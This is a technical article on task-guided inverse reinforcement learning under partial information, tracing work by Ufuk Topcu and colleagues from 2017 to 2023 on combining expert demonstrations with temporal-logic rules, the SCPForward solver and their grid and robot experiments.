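# Ufuk Topcu on task-guided inverse reinforcement learning under partial information

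## Adding written rules to demonstrations, 2017 to 2021

Task-guided inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the goals behind behaviour from recordings of an expert and written rules about the task. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) introduced it under that name in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, a paper about agents, such as robots, that see only part of their surroundings. The paper grew out of earlier work by Ufuk Topcu, one of its authors, in which the learner could see everything.

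Topcu is a professor of aerospace engineering and engineering mechanics at the University of Texas at Austin and leads its Center for Autonomy (*Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy*, University of Texas at Austin, 2026). His research combines reinforcement learning and control theory with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification (*Ufuk Topcu*, University of Texas at Austin).

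### Rewards, policies and partial views

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner instead infers a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of what the expert observed and did. It usually also learns a way of behaving similarly. IRL is useful for tasks such as driving across rough ground, which has no built-in score as a board game does. Engineers who write reward functions for such tasks mostly proceed by trial and error.

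The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states *s*, actions *a*, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. It also has a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent always knows its current state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

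A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes the assumption that the agent knows its state. In state *s* the agent receives an observation *z* with probability O(z | s), and different states can produce the same observation. In a maze where the agent senses only the neighbouring walls, one stretch of straight corridor looks like another. The agent can still hold a belief b(s), a probability for each state it might be in. After it takes action *a* and observes *z*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

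b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The best policy for a POMDP may need unlimited memory of past observations and actions, while in an MDP the current state is enough to choose the best action. The work up to 2020 stayed within MDPs partly for this reason.

Even with full observability, demonstrations do not determine the expert's reward function. *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (Wen, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that Topcu supervised, gives the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it is consistent with any demonstrations and useless for learning from them. Less trivial rewards can also be ambiguous, because one policy can be optimal for many reward functions, and those functions can have other optimal policies that behave quite differently. IRL algorithms therefore need a principle for choosing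 among reward functions. Some look for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin, and others look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. A written rule can add information about the task, which these principles do not.

### Three rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. It uses operators for time to combine statements that are true or false in each state, such as "this cell is a trap". The symbol ¬ means "not".

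The formula **G** ¬bad, read "always not bad", is true of a run in which the agent never enters a bad state. **F** goal, "eventually goal", is true of a run in which the agent reaches the goal at some point. The formula ¬obstacle **U** goal, "no obstacle until goal", is true of a run in which the agent reaches the goal without touching an obstacle on the way, whatever happens afterwards.

A finite recording can show that an agent reached its goal, or that it did so without hitting anything, but not that it will never enter a trap, because it might enter one after the recording ends. Since demonstrations are finite, the earliest work used only "co-safe" formulas, which a finite stretch of behaviour can satisfy whatever happens afterwards. These formulas can express avoidance only in the "until" form.

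### From a rule to a reward

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) starts from the problem that a policy learned through existing IRL methods can match the demonstrations on every statistical measure and still conflict with a goal they never made explicit. Those methods also give no assurance, before the policy runs, of how well it will meet such goals in places the expert never visited.

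Memory was also a problem, because IRL in an MDP assumes that the expert chooses each action from the current state alone, and many ordinary tasks require remembering earlier steps. Wen gives the example of dialling a telephone number, where the next digit depends on how many digits the caller has already dialled, not on which digit came last.

The solution to both begins with an automaton. Any co-safe formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the labels of the places the agent visits and updates its state after each one. It ends in an accepting state exactly when the agent has satisfied the formula. The automaton for ¬obstacle **U** goal needs only three internal states: under way, succeeded and failed. From under way, it moves to failed if it reads "obstacle" or to succeeded if it reads "goal", and then stays there.

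Next the learner combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of the combined model is a pair (s, q), where *s* is the agent's place in the world and *q* is the automaton's state. Action *a* leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability T(s, a, s′) if reading the label of *s′* takes *q* to *q′*, and with probability zero otherwise. The result is an ordinary MDP with more states. A policy that depends only on the current pair can still act differently before and after a milestone, because *q* records progress. Each demonstration translates into exactly one path through the combined model, and the expert need not know that the automaton exists.

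In this larger model Wen, Papusha and Topcu ran maximum-likelihood IRL, an existing algorithm. The reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by hand,

R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ,

and the policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q, where Q is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The algorithm adjusts the weights θ to minimise L(θ), the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. This alone brings the rule in only as a form of memory. To make the learner care whether it satisfies the rule, the three authors added a term for success. Let y(s, q) be the probability that the current policy satisfies the rule from the pair (s, q). It equals 1 in accepting states and 0 in states from which no accepting state is reachable. Everywhere else

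y(s, q) = Σₐ π(a | s, q) · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) y(s′, q′),

a linear system with a unique solution. The new objective is to minimise L(θ) − μ·Σy by gradient descent, where the constant μ sets how much likelihood the learner will give up for a better chance of success. The rule is thus one term in a trade-off. No constraint forces the policy to obey it.

### The 10-by-10 grid

The test was a path-planning task on a grid of 100 cells. The agent had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow cell without touching a red one. The automaton for this rule has six states, including one for success and one for failure. All the demonstrations began at the same blue cell and completed the task, and none passed through the upper right corner.

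The authors compared three learners, which differed in how much use they made of the rule. For each they calculated the probability of completing the task from every possible starting cell. One of the five features was the negative of the probability of hitting a red cell, so a large positive weight on it means that the learner has understood red cells as something to avoid. Wen gives the full figures:

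| What the learner used | Weight on avoiding red | Lowest probability of success | Average probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | −0.82 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.304 |
| Demonstrations and automaton | −0.01 | 0.430 | 0.954 |
| Demonstrations, automaton and success term | 8.19 | 0.962 | 0.999 |

With demonstrations only, the learner put its largest weight, 8.5, on a feature that marks moves seen in the demonstrations. It copied the expert where it could and did badly elsewhere. Its weight on avoiding red cells had the wrong sign. It failed partly because it lacked memory. Without the automaton, it had no record of whether it had already visited a green cell, and adding the automaton accounts for most of the rise in the average. But the learner still did not learn to avoid red cells, because the expert never went near enough to one for avoiding them to affect the likelihood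 much. Success also remained least likely in the corner that the demonstrations missed, and only adding the success term fixed this.

The figures in the bottom row should be discounted somewhat, because they measure the quantity that this learner's objective rewards. A further experiment, which varied μ, is more informative. The likelihood of the demonstrations hardly changed, while the average probability of success changed a great deal. Policies that keep the rule therefore fit the demonstrations about as well as policies that often break it. At least on this grid, the result directly measures how little the demonstrations revealed about the task.

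The researchers also tried an incomplete rule that left out the requirement to avoid red cells. The learner learned most of this avoidance from the demonstrations, and its overall performance fell only slightly, though it did much worse from some cells next to obstacles. According to the researchers, demonstrations can make up for a missing part of the rule only if the features can express it and it needs no extra memory. If the rule is missing a milestone, the automaton has no state to record it, and changing the reward weights cannot add one.

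All of this work assumed known transition probabilities, and its guarantee depends on their accuracy. It also assumed features that already identified green and red cells. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Regular Language Specifications*, Papusha, Wen and Topcu (2018) applied the idea to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman had posed the problem of recovering an objective from optimal behaviour in the 1960s. They again supplied the rule as an automaton, tested the method on a grid, and aimed to extend it to systems with continuous states. Among other groups doing similar work, Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let an expert supplement a demonstration with LTL rules, which their system turned into a training loss.

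### Asking the demonstrator for the rule

Somebody still had to write the rule down. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) inferred such rules from the demonstrations alone, but Wen doubted that anyone could do so accurately. Someone learning to repair cars from silent videos of a mechanic, with no explanation of what any step is for, would find that too many interpretations fit. To recover the structure of the job, a learner would generally need examples of both failure and success under many different conditions, and experts do not usually record their failures.

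In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Memarian, Xu and colleagues, including Wen and Topcu, had the learner obtain the failures through queries. The learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, the demonstrator tries to carry it out, and the environment indicates whether the task is complete. If it is, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations of the same sequence. The established L\* algorithm builds an automaton from the answers. The learner then fits a reward to the combined states, as in the 2017 work, but with a convolutional neural network instead of hand-made features. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the learner uses simulation to search for a sequence on which its automaton gives a different answer from the environment, and this counterexample starts another round of queries.

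The experiments used a simulated aircraft moving over a grid of buildings, trees, barrels and stones. In the hardest of three tasks, it had to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order counted as failure. An early hypothesis for this task accepted the correct sequence, but also a route that went from buildings to barrels and back before starting the sequence. The learner still found a correct automaton for all three tasks within three rounds.

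On ten new, randomly generated grids, the method had an average success ratio of 0.96 on the hardest task. IRL with four memory bits, one for each type of region, scored 0.11, and IRL with no memory scored 0.003. On the easiest task, the four-bit version scored 0.93, nearly as high as the full method's 0.95. Memarian and colleagues attribute the four-bit version's low score on the hardest task to the repeated visit to the buildings, since a bit can record that the aircraft has visited a region but not that it must return.

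The comparison is fair evidence that the automaton matters in tasks that depend on order and repetition. It is less clear how well the questioning would work in other tasks, because the method needs an environment that can show whether a sequence of subgoals completes the task. Much of what people want from a machine, such as a preference for one kind of ground over another, can't be checked this way, and the learner still relied on demonstrations for it.

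### The Army's terrain problem

The US Army Research Laboratory was interested in preferences about terrain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes the first year of a cooperative project to let future Army robots learn new behaviour from human teammates while still verifiably meeting their specifications. For example, a robotic ground vehicle might have to favour concealed routes or a certain type of terrain. If the robot's own classification of terrain is hard to explain to a soldier, showing the robot where to drive is easier than telling it.

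Demonstrations, however, seldom include bad ground, because a competent driver avoids it. A learner therefore cannot tell from them whether an unvisited place is merely less preferred, like grass, or dangerous, like a minefield. Lennon proposed that a designer or supervisor identify the dangerous areas in a written rule and leave the preferences to demonstration. Rules could also supply context, for example by requiring one kind of behaviour inside a secured area and another within range of enemy artillery.

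The project team applied the 2017 algorithm to a simulated environment called Camp Lejeune, part of the laboratory's software for autonomous vehicles. A grid of this environment would have about 250 by 250 cells, 625 times as many as the grid in the original experiment. There was no ready-made map, so the team had the simulated robot drive around the area of interest while its perception system labeled each patch of ground, then extracted a grid from the labels. They could then train the robot on this grid to prefer road to grass while keeping out of forbidden areas.

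The behaviour the robot learned from the demonstrations was unreliable, though Lennon reports no success rates to show how serious the problem was. He offers two possible explanations. One is uncertainty about the terrain, because the labels could change as the robot moved, and the same patch of ground might be labelled road at one moment and something else the next. The other is that what the robot learned in one place did not transfer to another. A policy from the 2017 method applies only to the grid on which it was trained, and nobody yet knew how well the learning would transfer between regions of Camp Lejeune or to other environments.

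The team dropped neural networks, although the 2020 results on new grids had given reason to expect that they would help with transfer. Learning the features and the task structure together had taken between 2,000 and 10,000 iterations on a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which Lennon judged prohibitive for the Army's simulator. He allowed that so much training might be worthwhile if its results carried over readily to other environments, but that was in doubt.

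The team turned to POMDPs to handle the shifting labels. An agent that plans from uncertain observations does not need a complete, fixed map, so it should cope better when the ground appears to change. Djeumou and colleagues worked out this version of the problem and first tried it in small environments, including a maze in which the agent senses only the walls beside it. The new model addressed uncertainty about where the robot was and what it was looking at, but not transfer, which Lennon listed as work for the second year.

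## How the 2022 method infers a reward from partial observations

Djeumou and colleagues published their POMDP method in 2022 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling. The learner starts with a POMDP that lacks only its reward function. It knows the rest of the model, including μ₀(s), the probability of starting in each state. It also has demonstrations, features f₁, …, fₖ and, if someone has written one, an LTL rule φ. From these it must find the feature weights θ₁, …, θₖ and a policy σ(a | z), which gives the probability of each action after each observation. The policy should meet three conditions:

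1. Its expected discounted total of every feature equals the expert's.
2. Among the policies that achieve this, it has the highest causal entropy, a measure of how random its actions are.
3. It satisfies φ with probability at least λ, a threshold that the user chooses.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward under any weights. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals therefore does as well as the expert, even if it has the weights wrong. This holds only if the features can express what the expert cares about.

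The learner's own totals, F(σ), follow from the model. The expert's totals have to come from recordings of observations and actions, in which the states are missing. The learner therefore turns each recording into a sequence of beliefs b₀, b₁, … by Bayes' rule and averages over the N recordings:

Fₑ = (1/N) Σ_recordings Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ bₜ(s) f(s, aₜ)

If the learner assigns probability 0.7 to the expert being on gravel at some step, that step adds a discounted 0.7 to the expert's gravel total.

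### Why causal entropy

Infinitely many combinations of reward and policy can match the expert's totals. Choosing the most random of these policies adds the fewest assumptions about the expert's behavior beyond what the totals imply. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues built an IRL method on this principle, using ordinary entropy, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

Ordinary entropy causes trouble when the world is partly random, because it measures the randomness of actions given the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Think of a driver who picks one of two roads before learning which is jammed. A model of the driver should not let the choice depend on the jam. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, dealt with information that arrives step by step in this way. Causal entropy conditions each action only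 on what has already happened. In its discounted form it is

H(σ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π(a | s) = Σ_z O(z | s) σ(a | z) is the chance that the policy takes action *a* when the true state is *s*.

Causal entropy also has a computational benefit, because maximising it in an MDP is a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also global. Maximising ordinary entropy is nonconvex even in an MDP, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. Methods that use ordinary entropy rely on approximations or assume that actions have deterministic outcomes.

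### What Choi and Kim had already done

Choi and Kim (2011) had already applied IRL to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, converting recordings into beliefs and comparing feature totals. Their algorithms alternate between computing the best policy for the current reward and looking for a reward that separates the expert from the policies found so far, in most versions by the widest margin. In one version, the new weights are the difference between the expert's feature totals and a running estimate of the learner's, which closely resembles the 2022 update.

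The methods differ more in what they assume about the expert. Choi and Kim assume the expert follows an optimal policy for the same POMDP that the learner faces. This assumption fails if the expert can see more than the learner or makes mistakes. Djeumou and colleagues argue that margin methods work well when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, but cannot resolve the ambiguity that imperfect demonstrations create. Choi and Kim had already found that their heuristic for choosing among rewards sometimes failed, and had suggested maximum-entropy IRL as one possible remedy.

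Choi and Kim also relied on an existing POMDP solver, which took about 79% of the computing time in their experiments with recorded demonstrations. Their largest problem had 129 states. The 2022 paper supplies its own solver and adds the written rule, but it does not run Choi and Kim's algorithms for comparison. The case for causal entropy over margins therefore depends on results from MDPs, which may or may not carry over to POMDPs.

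One of Choi and Kim's examples shows that learned reward weights closer to the true ones can produce a worse policy. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening one. Listening loses 1 point, opening the right door earns 10, and opening the wrong one loses 100. Lowering the reward for the right door to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a smaller numerical change, but it produces a worse policy, worth 1.02 instead of 1.93 under the true reward.

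### From policies to visit counts

Entropy and feature totals are both sums over infinitely many time steps. Djeumou and colleagues remove time by describing a policy through the visits it produces. Let v(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let v(s) = Σₐ v(s, a). Then v(s, a)/v(s) is just π(a | s), and the two quantities become

F(σ) = Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) v(s, a)

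H(σ) = −Σₛ,ₐ v(s, a) log [v(s, a)/v(s)].

The feature totals are linear in the counts. The entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of a weighted average of two sets of counts is at least the same weighted average of their entropies. Djeumou and colleagues prove this from the log-sum inequality, a standard result about sums of terms of the form x log(x/y).

Not every set of numbers describes possible behaviour. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

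v(s) = μ₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ T(s′, a, s) v(s′, a)

This "flow constraint" is also linear. If the learner could see the state, the derivation would end here, because the problem would be to maximise a concave function under linear constraints, which standard software does reliably.

Partial observability adds one more constraint:

v(s, a) = v(s) · Σ_z O(z | s) σ(a | z)

One constraint forces the policy to depend on observations, so that two states that always look the same get the same action probabilities. This constraint multiplies two unknowns, the visit counts and the action probabilities, which makes the problem nonconvex. Suppose one policy always turns left and mostly visits the first of two identical-looking junctions, while another always turns right and mostly visits the second. The average of their visit counts describes an agent that usually turns left at the first junction and right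 at the second. A policy that cannot tell the junctions apart cannot behave this way, so averaging two permissible solutions can produce one that is not permissible.

### Updating the weights

Exact matching may be impossible, either because the expert's totals are estimates from a few recordings or because the expert saw more than the learner can. The method therefore moves the matching condition into the objective:

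min over θ of max over σ of H(σ) + θ · (F(σ) − Fₑ)

The reward weights now act as prices on the mismatch. With θ fixed, the inner maximisation is the forward problem of finding a good policy for a given reward, here with a bonus for entropy. The outer minimisation then changes the weights by gradient descent with step size η:

θ ← θ − η (F(σ) − Fₑ)

The weight on gravel falls if the learner drives on gravel more than the expert did, and the weight on the goal rises if the learner reaches the goal less often. The learner starts with a uniformly random policy and repeats the two steps. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, describes the same scheme for any differentiable reward function, including a neural network.

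### SCPForward

The forward problem is the hard part, and the learner has to solve it again after every weight update. The team's algorithm, SCPForward, adapts sequential convex programming, which replaces a nonconvex problem with a series of easier approximations. Write σ̂ and v̂ for the current policy and its visit counts. Each round goes as follows:

1. **Linearise.** Replace the troublesome product with v̂(s) Σ_z O(z | s) σ(a | z) + (v(s) − v̂(s)) Σ_z O(z | s) σ̂(a | z). The only error is the change in visits multiplied by the change in policy, which is small if both changes are small. The entropy gets a linear approximation too.
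2. **Add slack.** The approximate constraints may contradict one another, so allow violations at a heavy penalty.
3. **Limit the step.** Require σ̂(a | z)/ρ ≤ σ(a | z) ≤ ρσ̂(a | z) for some ρ slightly above 1. This "trust region" keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for the approximation to hold.
4. **Solve** the resulting linear program.
5. **Recompute.** Keep the new policy but discard the program's visit counts, which may be wrong. Solve the flow equations for the counts that the policy really produces.
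6. **Accept or reject.** If the objective, calculated from the true counts, is at least as high as before, adopt the new policy and widen the trust region. Otherwise return to the old policy and narrow it. Stop when the region becomes very small.

The team added the recomputation. Existing schemes linearise the next round around the program's inaccurate counts, so errors can build up over rounds. SCPForward starts every round from a policy and counts that match it.

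Two details of the algorithm need care in a reimplementation. The papers penalise the sum of the slack terms, but these cancel across the actions in any state, so the penalty has to apply to their absolute values. The published settings also start ρ at 1.01 and divide it by 1.5 after a rejection, which would take it below 1, where no policy can satisfy the inequality in step 3. The procedure makes sense if it shrinks ρ − 1 instead.

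### Adding the rule and memory

The method represents the rule as an automaton, as in the earlier work. But this automaton reads infinite runs, so the rule can be any LTL formula, not just a co-safe one. Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, combines the automaton with the POMDP and finds the target states, from which the rule holds with probability 1. Satisfying the rule then means reaching a target state.

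The discounted counts would understate the probability of satisfying the rule. With γ = 0.9, they would give only 0.35 for an agent certain to reach a target state after ten steps. SCPForward therefore keeps a second set of counts without discounting, and stops counting once a run enters a target state, so each run contributes at most 1. The sum of these counts over the target states is the probability of satisfying the rule, and the linear program includes a constraint that it be at least λ.

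So far the policy has no memory. A finite-state controller adds a fixed number of memory states. One function chooses an action from the current observation and memory state, and another updates the memory. The software combines the controller's memory with the POMDP the same way it combines the automaton. A memoryless policy for the combined model is equivalent to a policy with memory for the original POMDP, so SCPForward works unchanged, though with more variables.

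### A constructed example

This hypothetical example does not come from the papers. An agent stands at junction A or junction B, with equal probability. Turning left at A or right at B leads to the goal, and the wrong turn leads to a dead end. The junctions look identical to the learner, but the expert can tell them apart and always turns the right way. The only feature is 1 when the agent reaches the goal, and the learner can recognise the goal. Discounting is negligible.

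The expert's total is 1. A memoryless learner that turns left with probability *p* has a total of ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, whatever *p* is. Every update therefore raises the goal weight by η/2. The learner's behaviour never changes, because *p* = ½ always maximises entropy, and the weight never converges. Its final value depends on how many updates the learner ran, so it doesn't measure how much the expert wanted to reach the goal. Memory would solve the problem only if something earlier on the path, such as a sign, distinguished A from B.

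The example can also include a slow detour that always reaches the goal, and a second feature that is 1 when the agent takes it. The expert reaches the goal every time without the detour. If the learner takes the detour with probability *d*, it makes a wrong turn with probability (1 − *d*)/2, so it still cannot match the expert. Each update raises the goal weight by η(1 − *d*)/2 and lowers the detour weight by η*d*. Since taking the detour raises the chance of reaching the goal only from 1/2 to 1, the effects of these changes on the learner's choice cancel when (1 − *d*)/4 = *d*, or *d* = 0.2. Without a rule, the learner therefore ends up making a wrong turn 40% of the time. That figure depends on the arbitrary choice to count a detour as 1.

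A rule that allows at most a 10% chance of a wrong turn requires (1 − d)/2 ≤ 0.1, so the learner must take the detour at least 80% of the time. The expert didn't need the detour, so no number of demonstrations would have taught the learner to take it. The rule adds information about what a learner who sees less than the expert should do.

### How far the guarantees reach

The problem statement requires the policy to satisfy the rule with probability at least λ. To keep the linear program solvable, Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm allows a lower probability but subtracts a penalty proportional to the shortfall. The rule is therefore one term in a trade-off, as it was in 2017. The experiments use a penalty factor of 10. If λ is 0.9, a policy that satisfies the rule with probability 0.8 loses one point, and a gain of more than one point in reward and entropy outweighs the loss.

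In the constructed example, the learner eventually stops following the rule. It cannot match the expert, so the weights keep growing and increase its incentive to avoid the detour. With a penalty factor of 10, weights that start at zero and a constant step size of 0.1, the learner takes the detour 80% of the time for about the first 40 updates. After that, the reward outweighs the penalty and *d* drifts back towards 0.2. Weights that grow without limit will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty, so a user would have to bound the weights, stop early or raise the penalty during training.

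A user can detect the shortfall before letting a robot use the policy, because SCPForward recomputes the undiscounted counts for each new policy. These counts give the policy's true probability of satisfying the rule on the model, which the user can compare with λ.

The guarantee on the policy's quality is weaker. SCPForward looks for a local optimum, but Djeumou and colleagues acknowledge in the extended paper that their general convergence result allows the search to oscillate between several limit points. Convergence to a single local optimum needs further regularity assumptions. A poor policy can also affect the weights, because F(σ) − Fₑ is the correct gradient only if σ is the best policy for the current weights. If a better policy exists, the update may move the weights in the wrong direction. Each call to SCPForward starts from the previous policy, so a poor local optimum can persist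 through many updates. Even with a perfect solver, the relaxed objective can have a different solution from the original one because the problem is nonconvex. If the learner's feature totals do match the expert's, however, the match holds regardless of how the learner found the policy.

The belief update uses the expert's action to predict where the expert went next, but ignores what the choice of action suggests about where the expert already was. Suppose that the feature in the constructed example were "turned the right way" instead of "reached the goal", and that the recordings contained only what the learner could observe. When the expert turns left, the belief is still half A and half B, so the expert's total is ½. The learner's total is also ½, so the gap is zero and the weight stays at its starting value. A human observer who knew that the expert could tell the junctions apart would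 conclude from the left turn that this was junction A. The papers also allow someone to supply the beliefs directly, which would avoid the problem if those beliefs included what the expert knew.

Makino (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, used a demonstrator's actions to learn about an uncertain model of the environment, assuming that the demonstrator knew the true model and acted optimally. A learner could reason about the hidden state from the expert's actions in the same way, but it would have to assume that the expert acts well according to a reward function it has not yet inferred. It would therefore have to estimate the state and the reward together.

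## What the experiments showed, from small mazes to a simulated ground robot

In 2022, Djeumou and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated grid problems. The extended paper, with Christian Ellis as a fifth author, added more tests and a simulated ground robot. It appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2023, and dblp lists it as article 103856 in volume 317.

The experts in the grid problems were computed policies. One was an optimal policy with access to the full state. The other was a locally optimal policy with 15 memory states that used only the learner's observations. Each provided ten demonstrations. Because the learner always had a partial view, comparing what it learned from the two experts shows how much information asymmetry reduced its performance. The researchers scored every policy by the true reward function, which they had chosen and the learner did not know.

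### The Maze

The Maze has 14 cells. Five form the top row, and three corridors of three cells run down from its left end, middle and right end. The exit is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the bottom cells of the outer two are bad states. The agent senses only which sides of its cell have walls and whether it is at the exit or in a bad state, so there are seven possible observations. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping.

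Six of the corridor cells look identical, with a wall on either side. The agent should go down in the middle corridor and up in the outer ones, but a policy without memory has to use the same action probabilities in all six cells. An agent with memory can work out which corridor it is in from the walls it has passed.

The learner had three features: −1 for every step, +1 for reaching the exit and −1 for being in a bad state. The rule was **G** ¬bad, "never enter a bad state", with a required probability of 0.9.

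Without the rule, the memoryless learner lost 57% of its reward when an expert with full information replaced the one with partial information, and a learner with ten memory states lost 18%. With the rule, neither learner lost much.

The size of the first loss is surprising, because full sight helps very little in this maze. The fully sighted expert earned 48.22 and the partially sighted one 47.83, a difference of less than 1%. The two experts were about equally good models to copy, so the loss must have come from the learning. One plausible explanation is that a memoryless learner cannot match either expert's feature totals, so its weights keep growing, and their final values depend heavily on small differences between the totals it is trying to match. The rule limits the harm by restricting the policy directly, whatever the weights are.

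The rule also covers something that the reward function's features could already express, so a learner with a suitable weight on bad states would have had little use for it. In the Maze, then, the rule corrected a failure to learn the right weights.

The researchers compared the method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Djeumou and colleagues trained it with full sight of the maze and no rule, then adapted the result to partial sight by computing beliefs. Their method did better than GAIL in every version except the memoryless one without the rule. The fairest comparison is with the version that had memory but no rule, since GAIL never received the rule and its beliefs served as a kind of memory. That version did better than GAIL even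 though GAIL had the advantage of training with full sight.

Another test used only the partially sighted expert and varied the number of demonstrations up to about 15. The learner with the rule earned clearly more, even with few demonstrations. So the rule does more than close the gap between what the expert and the learner can see.

### Where the rule was essential and where it was useless

The effect of the rule differed a great deal between the six problems:

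| Problem | Rule | Required probability | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Never enter a bad state | 0.9 | Removed nearly all the loss from information asymmetry |
| Obstacle | Touch no obstacle until reaching the exit | 0.9 | Reduced the loss |
| Rocks | Eventually reach the exit | 0.995 | Reduced the loss |
| Evade | Eventually reach the exit | 0.98 | Higher reward, less random behaviour |
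| Intercept | Eventually catch the other player | 0.98 | None |
| Avoid | Escape detection until reaching the exit | 0.98 | Learning failed without it |

In Avoid, the agent must reach an exit while two other players patrol the grid. It can see them only if they are close and it spends a turn scanning. The players follow fixed routes unknown to the agent, at uncertain speeds, so it cannot calculate where they are. The features reward reaching the exit and penalise collisions, detection and every action.

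With the rule, the learner found an optimal policy. Without it, the learner stayed where it was until it sensed a player nearby, and lost reward at every step. Its collision and detection totals were close to zero, as a good expert's would be, but it had not learned to leave. SCPForward may have got stuck here because it changes the policy in small steps, and an agent that is hiding successfully has to make a long series of correct moves before leaving increases its reward.

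The rule "no detection until exit" supplied the missing goal as well as a precaution, because it is true only of a run that reaches the exit. Djeumou and colleagues rely on this meaning of "until" when they define "eventually φ" as "true until φ", which would hold for every run if "until" did not require φ to happen. Every rule in the table except the Maze's requires the agent to reach the goal of the task.

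Intercept reverses the chase, so the agent must catch a player who is trying to leave the grid. The agent can move in eight directions and the player in only four, and the agent has a camera that covers the grid from west to east at its centre. With these advantages, a policy without memory is optimal. One feature rewards catching the player and another penalises an escape, so the reward function can express everything in the rule. Adding the rule to the demonstrations made no difference.

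Djeumou and colleagues conclude that the rule helps in problems where limited sight lowers the best achievable reward. Evade only partly fits this conclusion, because the rule raised the reward there even though a memoryless policy does nearly as well as a fully sighted one. The entropy bonus may be the reason, since requiring the policy to reach the exit 98% of the time leaves less room for randomness.

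All of these rules were correct. The 2022 experiments did not repeat the 2017 test of an incomplete rule, so they don't show how well the method works when the person writing the rule leaves something out. The experts were also close to perfect, although the researchers argue for causal entropy partly because it handles imperfect demonstrations better.

### Learning with no demonstrations

In the extended paper, Djeumou and colleagues ran the Maze without demonstrations to test what demonstrations contribute when a rule can contain the goal. The agent stood still when given only the rule, but when it was also given the true penalty for each step, it earned 47.83, the best possible score under partial information.

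Standing still satisfies the rule because an agent that never moves never enters a bad state. Once each step carries a penalty, the agent does best to end the run quickly. A run can end at the exit or in one of the two bad states. The rule excludes both bad states, so the agent heads for the exit even though it gets no reward for reaching it.

In this maze, then, the demonstrations had to convey only that sooner is better, which anyone able to write "never enter a bad state" could also have written. The Maze is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm works, but weak evidence that demonstrations can teach preferences that people find hard to put into words. The case for demonstrations is stronger when several features must be traded off and nobody knows how much weight to give each, for example when deciding how long a detour is worth taking to stay on a road.

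### How large a problem the solver can handle

Djeumou and colleagues also compared SCPForward with existing POMDP solvers on the forward problem. Each solver received the true reward function and had one hour on a desktop computer. Only SARSOP, which plans over beliefs, was competitive beyond the smallest problems. The table gives a selection of the results, with times in seconds:

| Problem | States | SCPForward reward | SCPForward time | SARSOP reward | SARSOP time |
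|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory | 17 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze, 10 memory states | 161 | 46.32 | 2.04 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Rocks | 550 | 19.68 | 12.2 | 19.83 | 0.05 |
| Intercept, no slipping | 1,321 | 19.83 | 10.28 | 19.83 | 13.71 |
| Intercept, 10% slipping | 1,321 | 19.81 | 13.18 | 19.81 | 81.19 |
| Avoid, no slipping | 2,241 | 9.86 | 34.74 | 9.86 | 9.19 |
| Avoid, 10% slipping | 2,241 | 9.86 | 14.63 | 9.86 | 210.47 |
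| Evade, 10% slipping | 2,081 | 96.79 | 26.25 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, larger grid | 19,797 | 9.72 | 3,503 | none | – |
| Evade, larger grid | 36,361 | 94.97 | 3,600 | none | – |

(The solvers' version of the Maze has three more states than the maze has cells. SARSOP needs no added memory states, because its beliefs already summarise the past.)

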